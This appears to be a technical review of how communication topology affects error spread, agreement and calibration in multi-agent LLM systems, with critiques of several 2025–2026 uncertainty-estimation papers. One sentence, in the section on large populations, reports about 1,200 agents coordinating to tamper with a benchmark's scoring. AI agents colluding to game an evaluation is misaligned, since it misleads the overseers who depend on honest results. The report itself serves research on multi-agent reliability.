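An answer can only influence the agents that read it, so the communication topology limits how far a mistake can spread and how alike the agents can become. Chains have done worst in most comparisons so far, and their agents' errors become the most alike. But more communication can also make agreement a better guide to accuracy. In one large comparison, vote share was on average closer to accuracy after a full-mesh debate than when the same agents answered independently.

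### How one error spreads

In the chain that Zhao and colleagues tested, work passes from a planner to a solver, then to a critic and finally to a judge, and none of them has a second, independent solution for comparison. Suppose the planner makes a mistake that the others would not have made on their own. If each of the three later agents overlooks the mistake 80% of the time, it survives to the end in 0.8³, or 51%, of cases. The later agents can also spoil a right answer. If each does so 10% of the time, a right answer survives in 73% of cases, and the judge can't restore a spoiled one because it never sees the earlier version.

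In a star topology, a worker's mistake reaches only the orchestrator, which also reads the other workers' answers. A mistake by the orchestrator is more dangerous. In Zhao and colleagues' star, workers in round 2 read the question and the orchestrator's feedback but not their own earlier answers, so all three could adopt a mistake in that feedback at once.

In a full mesh, every agent reads the mistake after one round, but it also has its own answer and all the others to compare it with. This makes a lone mistake easy to outvote. If most agents made the same mistake, however, the few that were right are outnumbered. In the hybrid, workers read another worker's mistake directly, and the orchestrator may also repeat it in its feedback. A correction can spread in the same two ways.

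A tree combines answers in stages. Agents at the bottom answer alone, each parent reads its two children's answers and writes its own, and this repeats until a single agent at the top gives the final answer. A mistake in one branch never reaches the others, but a parent whose children disagree has no majority to follow.

### Entropy and accuracy in four designs

Zhao and colleagues measured how often token entropy fell from round 1 to round 2 in each design, and how the group's accuracy compared with a single agent's.

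| Design | Model calls in two rounds | Samples in which entropy fell | Accuracy compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 8 | 96.8% | −0.4 points |
| Star | 8 | 93.4% | −1.8 points |
| Debate | 6 | 88.9% | −2.0 points |
| Chain | 8 | 78.8% | −5.8 points |

The designs in which entropy fell most often also lost the least accuracy. If falling entropy mainly meant that agents were copying one another's mistakes, we would expect those designs to lose the most. Still, four designs are too few to establish a relationship, and they differ in more than their communication graphs. The chain may have lost accuracy because its roles are restrictive, whereas every debate agent can solve the problem its own way. The debate figures also exclude the programming problems.

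The amount of text that agents can reuse may explain part of the difference in entropy. In round 2 of the chain, only the planner rereads the first round, while the hybrid's workers see the orchestrator's feedback and all their peers' earlier answers. However, entropy fell more often in the star than in the debate, even though debate agents read much more of one another's work.

Comparing entropy levels between designs is even less informative. Within each design, groups were more often wrong when agents' entropy peaked sharply. Across designs, the relationship reversed. The chain had the lowest peaks and the lowest accuracy, while the single agent had the highest of both. The chain's instructions may be responsible, since its planner was not allowed to calculate and its judge only gave an answer, which left them fewer difficult choices to make as they wrote.

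Zhao and colleagues also ran their causal analysis separately for each design. In the star, hybrid and chain, the main direct cause they identified was peak entropy in the tokens of the final answer, with estimated effects of −0.25, −0.45 and −0.31 on the chance of being right. In the debate, it was high peak entropy among the agents in round 1, so they concluded that debaters need to converge early. But the single agent had the largest estimate for answer-token entropy (−0.47), so the link between that entropy and wrong answers doesn't depend on communication. As with the pooled results, harder questions could produce these patterns without any causal effect of entropy.

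When Zhao and colleagues extended the groups from two rounds to five, only the star gained accuracy consistently. The debate and the hybrid often got worse. An orchestrator that collects the workers' results and sends back one set of comments may use the extra rounds better than peers that keep reacting to one another. Token entropy hardly changed after round 2, so growing certainty doesn't seem to explain the star's improvement. The test covered only two small models, and it gave the star 20 model calls instead of 8.

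### The same agents with and without communication

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, study the communication graph separately from the agents' jobs. They created 20 agents by combining four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 3-12B and Phi-4) with five prompting styles, such as answering directly or making a plan first. The agents answered questions independently and then in a full mesh, a chain and a star (which the paper calls hub-and-spoke), and 15 of them also answered in a tree. The questions came from five benchmarks covering trivia, common misconceptions, expert knowledge, grade-school maths and mixed reasoning tasks.

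Two details of the set-up affect the results. In this chain, each agent reads the answers of all the earlier agents, not just the one before it, and the order changes from run to run. The group's answer is always the agents' most common answer, so the hub of the star has only one vote in 20. The star results are therefore weak evidence about an orchestrator that writes the final answer itself.

The main measure is error correlation, which is 1 if two agents are always right and wrong on the same questions and 0 if one agent's result gives no information about the other's. It was about 0.35 for independent agents with different base models and prompts, presumably because the same questions are hard for many models. The table shows how much each topology added to this. It also gives two counts that follow from the graphs: how many agents read at least one other agent, and the most final answers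 that one early mistake could influence, including the mistaken answer itself.

| Topology | Agents that read others | Answers one mistake can reach | Added error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 of 20 | 2 | 0.012 |
| Tree | 7 of 15 | 4 | 0.068 |
| Full mesh | 20 of 20 | 20 | 0.118 |
| Chain | 19 of 20 | 20 | 0.179 |

The star and the tree rank as expected from these counts, but the chain adds more correlation than the full mesh even though slightly fewer of its agents read another agent's answer. This is probably because debaters first read independent answers, while later agents in a chain read answers that earlier ones have already influenced. If the second agent copies the first, the third sees two votes for the same answer that look independent. Debaters also start from their own answers, unlike agents in a chain.

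Liu and colleagues' model of debate includes a formula for correlated votes, which can be used to estimate how many independent voters a group of agents is equivalent to. Before communicating, 20 agents with a correlation of 0.354 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent voters. Communication lowers this number to 2.0 in the full mesh and 1.8 in the chain, so most of the loss of independence occurs before the agents communicate.

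Using different base models seems to help more than using different prompts. Two agents with the same base model had an error correlation 0.104 higher than other pairs, while sharing a prompting style added only 0.009. However, the same table lists a shared base model as explaining 0.00% of the variation in correlation. An effect of 0.104 should explain about 5%, so either the 0.104 or the 0.00% is probably a mistake.

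### Which changes come from communication

Error correlation doesn't show whether agents changed their answers for better or worse, so Huang and colleagues compared each agent's answer in a group with the answer it gave on its own to the same question. The first and third columns of figures give the percentage of agents right on their own that were wrong in the group. The second and fourth give the percentage of agents wrong on their own that were right in the group. TruthfulQA is a benchmark on common misconceptions.

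| Topology | TruthfulQA, right to wrong | TruthfulQA, wrong to right | GSM8K, right to wrong | GSM8K, wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 23.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 24.9 |
| Full mesh | 25.6 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 54.7 |
| Tree | 30.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 43.7 |
| Chain | 31.7 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 54.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the chain's harmful effect was about 9 percentage points. Huang and colleagues highlight that 32% of right agents became wrong in the chain, but 23.1% also became wrong in the star, mostly through random variation between runs. The star is close to a no-communication control because 19 of its 20 agents read nobody.

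On GSM8K, the chain and the full mesh changed no more right answers to wrong ones than the star did, but corrected more than twice as many wrong answers. An agent that reads a correct solution to a word problem can often follow it. On TruthfulQA, only about a fifth of the independent answers were right, so agents mostly read wrong answers that sounded plausible.

The tree looks worse than its modest error correlation suggests. Eight of its 15 agents are at the bottom and read no other agent's answers. If these eight lost right answers on TruthfulQA at the star's rate of 23%, the seven agents above them must have lost about 39%, more than agents in the chain did. Reading just two answers may be particularly risky when most answers are wrong, because both will often be wrong.

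Large changes among individual agents can also cancel out. In the chain, about 7% of all TruthfulQA answers changed from right to wrong and a similar share changed from wrong to right, so average individual accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. In the full mesh, it rose by 3.2 points. Some of that gain may come from reconsideration, because debate agents answered twice and the study has no control in which agents answer a second time without communicating.

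### When agreement misleads in either direction

Vote share can overstate or understate how likely a group's answer is to be right. It can be too high when agents talk one another into the same wrong answer. The paper's term for this false consensus is "communication-induced over-confidence", and its main example is the chain on TruthfulQA. Scattered wrong answers can make vote share too low. If 8 of 20 agents give the right answer and the other 12 each give a different wrong one, the vote share is only 40%, although no other answer has more than one vote. This happened with independent agents on GSM8K, where the group was right more often than its vote share suggested.

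Averaged over the five benchmarks, the expected calibration error of vote share was 0.180 for independent agents, 0.146 after a full-mesh debate, 0.148 for the tree, 0.176 for the star and 0.195 for the chain. Full-mesh debate made the agents' errors more alike, but the size of the majority was a better estimate of how likely the majority was to be right.

Communication can shrink the average gap between a group's vote share and its accuracy while making the group more overconfident on a benchmark where it is usually wrong. As a made-up example, suppose a group is right 95% of the time on each of four easy benchmarks, with an average vote share of 75%, and 20% of the time on a hard one, with an average vote share of 45%. The gap is 20 points on each easy benchmark and 25 on the hard one, for an average of 21. If communication raises every vote share by 10 points without changing accuracy,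 the gap shrinks to 10 points on each easy benchmark and grows to 35 on the hard one, so the average falls to 15.

The ECE also varied widely across the five benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.083 for the full mesh and 0.163 for the chain, while debating and independent agents differed by only 0.034. A different selection of benchmarks could therefore reverse the ranking. A lower ECE also doesn't mean that vote share got better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

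Accuracy varied less. The vote was right on 62.4% of the test questions with independent agents, 65.0% in the full mesh, 63.8% in the chain, 63.0% in the star and 61.8% in the tree. Debate did better here than in many of the earlier experiments, perhaps because these groups mix four models, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

### A calibrator that takes the graph into account

The same vote share can mean different things, so Huang and colleagues trained a calibrator, CAGE-CAL, that uses the vote and how it came about to estimate the chance that the group's answer is correct. For each question, CAGE-CAL builds one graph of the agents after communication and another of the same agents answering independently.

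Each agent is a node in a graph. For each agent, the calibrator records how probable the agent's own text was, whether the agent supports the most common answer, and a numerical summary of that answer. A link between two agents records whether one read the other's output and how often they were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. Other links join whole groups, such as all agents with the same base model or the same answer. A neural network turns each of the two graphs into a list of numbers, and the final step uses both lists and the difference between them.

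CAGE-CAL had an average ECE of 0.056, compared with 0.180 for raw vote share over all topologies and 0.070 for the best simple rescaling of vote share. Its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.728 for vote share and 0.735 for the best competing method, DiscoUQ-LLM, which learns from summaries of how the agents disagree. When the researchers left one topology out of training and tested the calibrator on it, the AUROC was still 0.822. Telling a language-model judge which topology the group had used only raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.713.

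The comparison with independent agents, which gives the method its name, added little to its performance. The graph after communication alone gave an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the independent graph raised it by 0.006, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. A developer could therefore leave out the independent graph and avoid running the agents a second time. The result also weakens the paper's claim that the gains come from measuring how communication changed the agents' dependence on one another.

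The calibrator may work partly by recognising types of question. It has information about which benchmark a question comes from, what the answers look like and how the agents did on similar questions. The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks, where AUROC rose from 0.66 with vote share to 0.90 with the calibrator. A calibrator that learned which of these tasks the agents find hard would do well there without using any information about communication. Testing it on a benchmark absent from training would help to settle this, but the study held out only topologies and individual questions.

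Huang and colleagues also used the calibrator to choose a topology for each question, by running all five and taking the answer with the highest estimated chance of being right. This scored 67.2%, compared with 65.0% for taking the answer with the highest vote share, 65.2% for using the best single topology on each benchmark, and 73.4% for a perfect selector. The calibrated scores are therefore more comparable between topologies than vote shares are, but a gain of two points over the best single topology is modest for five times the computation.

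### The orchestrator's position

A star topology appears to do little harm when its hub has one vote in 20, but in many practical systems the hub is an orchestrator that divides the task, decides which worker acts next and writes the final answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested designs of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using commercial models on tasks that require tools. They report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while central coordination limited this to 4.4. Independence was the worst option in these tests because errors passed into the result unchecked.

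These factors are hard to interpret as differences in accuracy. Single agents failed on far more than 6% of the tasks in these benchmarks, so a group failing 17.2 times as often would have to fail on more than 100% of them. It seems safer to use the factors only to rank how well the designs contain errors. The ranking fits the earlier account of the star, in which the orchestrator can compare a worker's mistake with other results before it spreads.

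The drawback of using an orchestrator is that the whole system depends on it. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people classify failures in four multi-agent systems that used GPT-4o as the orchestrator. These annotators attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator's planning or choice of workers and the rest to the workers. Some of the orchestrator's failures began with a worker's error that the orchestrator had to repair, so the split doesn't reliably show the original cause.

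They also propose an equation for how uncertain an orchestrator is over time. The entropy in question is different from every measure discussed so far. It concerns which of seven workers to call next, so an orchestrator can have low entropy because it is sure that a web search comes next, even if it has no idea what the answer is. The equation is

H(t) = A·e^(−γt)·sin(ωt + φ) + β·ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term oscillates and dies away as the orchestrator works out the task, and the second rises slowly as the orchestrator's context fills with earlier messages. H₀ is a constant level of uncertainty. The researchers fitted the curve to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and interpreted each parameter as a property of the orchestrator. For example, β is supposed to measure how badly a growing context distracts it.

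The good fit is weak evidence for this interpretation because the curve has six adjustable parameters and the main fits cover six steps, so it can match almost any sequence of six averages. The paper also misinterprets some of the fitted values. It reports an "initial entropy" of 8.4 for GPT-4.1, but with seven workers, entropy can't exceed log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The 8.4 is the size of the oscillation before damping, and the actual initial entropy also depends on φ and H₀.

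The derivation has a more basic problem. It treats the effect of context as diffusion, like a drop of ink spreading in water, and obtains an entropy of ½ ln t plus a constant. In bits, this means that β should be about 0.72, but the fitted values for the six models range from 0.87 to 1.37. The paper suggests that a different rate of diffusion could account for other values, but changing the rate only moves the whole curve up or down without changing β. The logarithm also grows forever, while entropy has a maximum, in this case 2.81 bits. With DeepSeek-V3.1's value of 1.37, the context term alone would add 4.2 bits by step 20.

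The equation describes the measured curves but doesn't explain them, and the experiments behind it are more informative. Replacing the workers' outputs with correct evidence reduced the fitted oscillation from 3.16 to 0.49, while inserting errors instead increased it to 9.85. An orchestrator's uncertainty about what to do next therefore seems to depend strongly on the quality of the messages it receives.

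### Does topology still matter in large populations?

Two papers from October 2026 study much larger groups and have nearly opposite titles. Such groups already exist. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while coordinating to tamper with a benchmark's scoring.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measures credence, the probability an agent gives to a statement being true. The 45 statements include true ones and popular misconceptions, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. The agents are copies of eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model gives its credence as a two-digit number. Dhayalkar averages all possible numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities for the digits, to avoid the random variation from sampling a single answer.

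In 73,080 controlled exchanges, an agent with a known credence read a peer's credence and gave a new one. The peer's effective weight is

weight = (new − old) / (peer − old)

Suppose an agent starts at 0.4 and its peer is at 0.6. The peer's weight is the fraction of this gap that the agent moves toward the peer. If the agent moves to 0.5, the weight is 0.5, as in the averaging model. If it moves to 0.7, past its peer, the weight is 1.5. If it moves to 0.3, away from its peer, the weight is −0.5. The agents often moved past or away from their peers, which breaks the rules of averaging. The wording of the peer's message also changed its weight.

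Dhayalkar then fitted an update rule to each model and simulated populations of 10,000 agents. Algebraic connectivity, which is low when a network is easy to cut into separate parts, explained almost none of the variation in the final beliefs. The models' own drift in credence mattered far more. If each round of exchanges raises the average credence by 0.01, a population that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 70 rounds. For four of the eight models, populations became confident in false claims regardless of their network.

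The title overstates this result. In the averaging model, connectivity mainly determines how fast agents agree. If influence between agents is mutual and equal, every connected graph leads to the same final belief, the average of the initial ones, so connectivity wouldn't predict the final belief there either. The populations' drift away from their initial average does contradict the averaging model. But if the drift in each exchange is the same on every graph, as the paper's proof assumes, the graph can't change where the population ends up.

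*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies conventions, which have no right answer. In its "naming game", two connected agents each choose one of two words and score points if their choices match. Agents remember their last five interactions and have no explicit goal of making the whole population agree. The researchers simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, based on how likely Llama 3.1-70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 were to choose each word given each possible memory.

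Topology had a large effect on how quickly populations agreed. For three of the four models, agreement was fastest when any agent could meet any other and slowest when each had only four fixed neighbours. With QwQ-32B, populations with four neighbours took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as fully connected ones, depending on the words. With sixteen neighbours, they took less than 1.8 times as long. Llama was less predictable, and for three pairs of words the order was reversed.

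The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word in every condition. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" always won on the sparse network.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, the model's own bias usually determines what the population ends up believing or saying. Dhayalkar tests whether connectivity predicts that final state, while much of the effect Passaro and colleagues find is on how long agreement takes. The exceptions are still a real difference, which may be due to memory. Dhayalkar's simulated agents react only to current credences, whereas agents in the naming game that keep the same neighbours can build up a shared history and maintain a local convention. On sparse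 networks, this produced agreement for one pair of words that never reached it when everyone could meet, but only if connections between neighbours lasted.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, also find that the effect of memory depends on topology. They ran a naming game with ten letters on eight networks of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three neighbours. Networks with tight clusters joined by a few bridges kept more competing conventions than evenly mixed ones. Longer memory slowed the mixed networks down. It made the clustered networks settle faster, but their agents stopped changing their answers without having agreed on one.

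Topology mattered most when some agents refused to change. Passaro and colleagues took populations that had already settled on one of two words, placed agents in them that always used the other, and measured how many it took to overturn the convention. On the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, it took a median of 3% of the population when these agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in populations where any agent could meet any other, so tests without a network can overstate a population's robustness.

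## Estimating reliability and keeping disagreement informative

After a debate, the final vote is often unanimous whether the answer is right or wrong. But the record of the conversation also contains the earlier votes and, for some models, the token probabilities. Several research groups have tried to turn this record into a score for how far a user should trust the answer. These scores help, but often only slightly more than simple summaries such as the average disagreement over all rounds.

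### Unanimous votes with different histories

In *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-4B debate 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds. All three agents gave the same final answer in 10,696 of these debates. The table sorts those debates by how many times an agent changed its answer.

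| Changes of answer | Debates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,004 | 76.9% |
| 1 | 1,595 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 486 | 44.4% |
| 3 or more | 611 | 38.8% |

A user who sees only the 3–0 vote would expect the answer to be right 69% of the time. The figure is 77% if no agent ever changed its answer and 46% if any did. If a debate ends in unanimity without any changes, the agents must have agreed from the first recorded round, which seems to be the blind round. Much of the information in the history is therefore about whether the agents agreed before they read one another's answers, and a developer only needs to keep the blind votes to learn that.

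Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, condense the voting record into three scores:

- The within-agent score combines how often agents change their answer between rounds with the share of agents whose last answer differs from their first.
- The between-agent score is the share of pairs of agents that disagree, averaged over the rounds.
- The system-level score is the average of three numbers: the entropy of the final vote on a scale from 0 to 1, a 1 if anyone dissents (otherwise 0), and the share of agents whose removal would change the group's answer.

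For example, a 4–1 vote between two answers has an entropy of 0.72. It gets 1 for having a dissenter and 0 because removing any one agent would not change the result, so its system-level score is (0.72 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.57. Any unanimous vote scores 0.

Tang and colleagues tested the scores on debates between five different open models, including Llama 4 Scout, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K's grade-school word problems, the system-level score averaged 0.67 when the group was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. This large gap depends on the wrong groups failing to agree. The score can't exceed 1 and is 0 for a unanimous vote, so an average of 0.67 means that at least two thirds of the failed debates ended in a split vote. In Shu's panels of code judges, every remaining error was unanimous after three rounds, so this score would have missed all of them.

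Zhang and colleagues tested the system-level score on five other models, with three benchmarks per model and two debate protocols, and its AUROC averaged only 0.65. In the Qwen3-4B debates described above, it was 0.582, almost the same as for the final vote share alone (0.584). This makes sense because 89% of those debates ended unanimously, which gives the score no basis for distinguishing them.

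### Tracking agreement over the rounds

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SAUCE, updates a confidence estimate after every round. It uses the vote share M and the average token entropy R. If the estimate after the last round was μ and its variance was v, SAUCE first shrinks the estimate slightly and adds some uncertainty:

m = λμ and s = λ²v + q

It then moves the estimate towards the new vote share:

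μ(new) = m + α(M − m), where α = s / (s + R)

The new variance is (1 − α)s. When token entropy is low, α is large and the estimate moves most of the way to the latest vote share. This update is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar readings. The final score is the average of μ over all rounds.

For ordinary debate, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and q to 0.1, and start μ at 0 and v at 0.25. The table shows the results of these settings for three made-up groups.

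| Votes in the three rounds | Token entropy R | μ after round 1 | μ after round 2 | μ after round 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0, 3–0, 3–0 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 2–1, 3–0, 3–0 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 3–0, 3–0, 3–0 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the estimate rises from 0.77 to 0.94 although neither the votes nor the entropy changed. Zhang and colleagues report that confidence rises over the rounds whether a debate reaches the right or wrong answer, and settles higher when the answer is right. Part of the rise comes from the method, because the estimate starts at 0 and takes several rounds to catch up with the vote share, so the gap between right and wrong debates is more meaningful than the rise itself.

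The last row shows how SAUCE can rank groups that were unanimous throughout. A plain average of vote shares gives them all the same score, but SAUCE gives a lower score to groups with higher token entropy. About two thirds of the Qwen3-4B debates on MMLU-Pro were unanimous in all three rounds, so breaking these ties may explain much of SAUCE's advantage there (an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.686 for average disagreement).

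Zhang and colleagues also fed the rounds to SAUCE in random order. The AUROC fell to 0.725, so about half of the gain over average disagreement didn't depend on the order of the rounds. In four of the six combinations of model and benchmark they tested this way, the original order was either worse than the alternatives or less than one point better.

Across the five models, SAUCE had average AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.77, while the best competing method for each model scored between 0.64 and 0.68. On one very hard set of reasoning puzzles, the scores from GPT-5.4-mini's debates were no better than chance. SAUCE needs no extra model calls and only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so it works with some closed models.

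### Why three rounds are not three pieces of evidence

Unanimous votes in three successive rounds count as three separate confirmations only if the votes are independent. Suppose a unanimous vote is four times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, and that before any vote the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. One unanimous vote makes the odds 4 to 1 that the answer is right, or 80%. Three independent votes would make them 64 to 1, or 98.5%. But if the agents in rounds 2 and 3 just repeat what they wrote in round 1, the later votes add no evidence and the probability stays at 80%.

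Real debates are somewhere in between, though the Qwen3-4B groups that were unanimous in every round were right only 77% of the time. The filter behind SAUCE assumes that each round's vote share has an independent error around the hidden belief. This assumption fails when agents copy a mistake from one round to the next, because the error repeats. The hidden belief is supposed to be the group's belief that its answer is correct, but the filter observes only agreement, so it would track growing agreement just as smoothly if the answer were wrong.

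Earlier rounds are still worth keeping because they contain evidence that is missing from later ones. In a 15-round test with Qwen3-4B, the token probabilities in the latest round became less and less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, until they were close to useless. SAUCE's AUROC stayed roughly level from round 3 to round 15 because its average still included the early disagreement.

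### Uncertainty that passes from agent to agent

SAUCE needs every agent to answer the same question in every round. In a chain, a planner may produce no answer at all, and the last agent may write very confidently about a result that rests on the planner's mistake. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, address this by passing each agent's estimated risk of error on to the agents that read it:

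r = 1 − (1 − u) · Π (1 − aₚ·rₚ)

Here u is the agent's own risk of making a mistake, rₚ is the total risk of error for an agent p that it reads, and aₚ is the chance that it accepts p's mistake. The product covers all the agents it reads. An agent's output is right only if it makes no mistake of its own and inherits none.

In an example chain, a planner, a solver and a judge have their own risks of making a mistake of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, respectively. The solver accepts 90% of the planner's mistakes, and the judge accepts 80% of the solver's.

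- The planner reads nobody, so its total risk is 0.20.
- The solver's total risk is 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.20), or 0.262.
- The judge's total risk is 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.262), or 0.289.

The final answer's estimated risk of being wrong would be 10% based on its own text alone, but it is 29% using the formula. If the solver accepted only a quarter of the planner's mistakes, the solver's risk would fall to 14.5% and the judge's to 20.4%.

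We don't know how likely a real agent is to accept a mistake, so PropUQ-MAS asks each agent how much it relied on each message. Agents that had read a wrong answer repeated the error in 5% of cases when their reported reliance was in the lowest range and in 97% when it was in the highest.

In one of the paper's examples, four painters work for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each painter worked. The answer is 9 × 21 = 189. Two of three expert agents divided this by four and got 47.25. The summarising agent reported high reliance on both and low reliance on the agent with the right answer, and it gave its own wrong conclusion a risk of only 0.10. The formula raised this to 0.469, which is a useful warning but still means the wrong answer was rated slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

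The experiments used groups of four Qwen3 or Gemma 3 agents on word problems, medical exam questions and code. The improvement was largest on the medical questions. In a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791 with risk stated by the agents and from 0.754 to 0.842 with risk computed from token probabilities. On the word problems, a chain of Qwen3-4B agents stating their own risk improved only from 0.466 to 0.501, which is still chance level. The method can also indicate where a mistake entered the conversation. For the third agent in the medical chain, AUROC rose from 0.671 to 0.789, with GPT-5.5 judging whether the agent's reasoning was wrong.

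The communication graph may contribute little to these gains. If every agent accepts everything it reads, the final risk in a chain is 1 minus the product of each agent's chance of avoiding its own mistake, so the order of the agents makes no difference. Setting all acceptance scores to 1, which applies this assumption, lowered AUROC by only 0.011 on average over nine tests with Qwen3-8B. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from looking at every agent's uncertainty and not just the last one's.

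The formula also assumes that mistakes from different sources are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose a summariser has a 10% risk of its own and fully trusts an expert with a 20% risk. Its total risk is 28%. If it reads three such experts, the formula gives 54%. But if all three are copies of one model and are always right or wrong together, the true risk is still 28%. If the experts had instead reached the same answer independently, their agreement should lower the risk, but the formula cannot account for that. In a debate over several rounds, it can also count one mistake many times as different agents repeat it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the independence assumption as a limitation. The scores are safer to use for ranking answers than as probabilities.

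### Confidence in the messages an agent has read

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, also use the whole conversation, but let what an agent reads affect how much weight its new reply gets. Each reply has a confidence c, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its full text. These values are negative, and those closer to zero mean more confidence. UMAS then keeps a running confidence for each agent:

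c(running, new) = (1 − w) · c(running, old) + w · c(reply)

The weight w is larger when the peers were more confident than the agent. Suppose an agent with a running confidence of −100 reads a peer at −50 and then writes a reply at −60. Then w is 0.62, and the running confidence improves to about −75. If the peer had been at −200, w would be 0.27 and the running confidence would improve only to about −89. The final uncertainty score is the average over all agents and rounds, with the sign reversed.

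Li and colleagues describe w as approaching 1 when peers are highly credible, but their formula caps it at 0.73, which it reaches only if a peer gives its text a probability of 100%. A more basic weakness is that the method treats confidence as credibility. If all the agents confidently make the same mistake, each one's confidence counts as support for the others, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that UMAS can't detect this.

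On two debate protocols and five benchmarks, with 200 questions from each benchmark, UMAS had an average AUROC of 0.749 with Llama 4 Scout and 0.740 with GPT-4o mini. The best method that uses only the final output had 0.630 and 0.649. As with PropUQ-MAS, most of the improvement came from a simple part of the method. Averaging the raw confidence of every message, without any weighting by peers, gave 0.703 and 0.715. UMAS did worst on programming, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.65.

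The researchers also used UMAS to choose the most certain of five complete debates, much as the Entropy Judger does. With GPT-4o mini, this raised accuracy on a set of algebra questions from 83.7% to 96.3%. This takes five times the computation of a single debate, and the comparison omits the obvious baseline, a majority vote among the same five debates.

### Repeated runs and independent models

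If a developer can run the whole group many times, the variation between runs is another source of evidence. In *Every Response Counts*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) run each group ten times and compare everything the agents write, including the results of tool calls. Their method, MATU, converts each step of the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It arranges these lists by run, agent and step in a three-dimensional block called a tensor, whose edges are uneven because the runs can differ in length.

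MATU then approximates the block using a small number of shared patterns. If all ten runs follow the same line of reasoning, a few patterns reproduce them almost exactly. If their reasoning differs, a large error remains. MATU repeats this with different numbers of patterns and adds up the errors to get an uncertainty score. As defined, the error isn't divided by the length of the conversation, so a long discussion may look uncertain simply because it has more steps to reconstruct.

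MATU's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 and averaged 0.65 across GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B in three group designs. It beat the other methods in all 27 comparisons on mathematics and knowledge questions, but none of those methods simply counted how many of the ten runs gave the same final answer. Counting would take much less computation than a tensor decomposition, and without that comparison it's unclear what the rest of the conversation adds.

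Liu and colleagues compared MATU with their own method, PropUQ-MAS, on the medical questions, using a chain of Qwen3-8B agents. MATU had an AUROC of 0.718 and took 41 seconds per question, while PropUQ-MAS with token probabilities reached 0.842 in 1.3 seconds. The last agent's token probabilities alone also did better than MATU, at 0.754.

In *CoE*, Sun and colleagues propose Collaborative Entropy, which requires several answers from each model but no conversation between models. With equal weights, it equals pooled entropy, which is the sum of within-model uncertainty and disagreement between models. On 200 trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.683 with two models and 0.772 with three, compared with 0.670 and 0.687 for average within-model entropy.

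The gain with two models is too small to be convincing. Sun and colleagues list average within-model entropy both as a competing method and as a component of their own, and note that the two are numerically the same, yet the AUROCs they report for them differ by 0.004 with two models and 0.014 with three. The gain of 0.085 with three models is more convincing, but using their method to discard the most uncertain answers didn't raise accuracy any more than using within-model entropy alone.

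Collaborative Entropy is best used in the blind round, when the models still answer independently. After a debate, the models often no longer disagree with each other, so the measure reflects only the uncertainty within each model.

### How much the complicated methods add

Published studies mostly compare these estimators with single-model methods, which use one final output. Comparing each estimator with a simpler score that uses much of the same information is more informative.

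| Method | Simpler score | AUROC, simpler score | AUROC, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUCE | Average disagreement over rounds | 0.684 | 0.702 |
| PropUQ-MAS | Every agent accepts everything it reads | 0.653 | 0.664 |
| UMAS, Llama 4 Scout | Average confidence of all messages | 0.703 | 0.749 |
| UMAS, GPT-4o mini | Average confidence of all messages | 0.715 | 0.740 |
| Collaborative Entropy, three models | Average within-model entropy | 0.687 | 0.772 |

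The rows use different models and questions, so they don't show which method is best. The full method usually improves AUROC by only one to five points over a simple summary. The exception is Collaborative Entropy, which gains more through a simple addition, disagreement between models. A developer who averages disagreement over all rounds, including the blind one, probably gets most of SAUCE's benefit.

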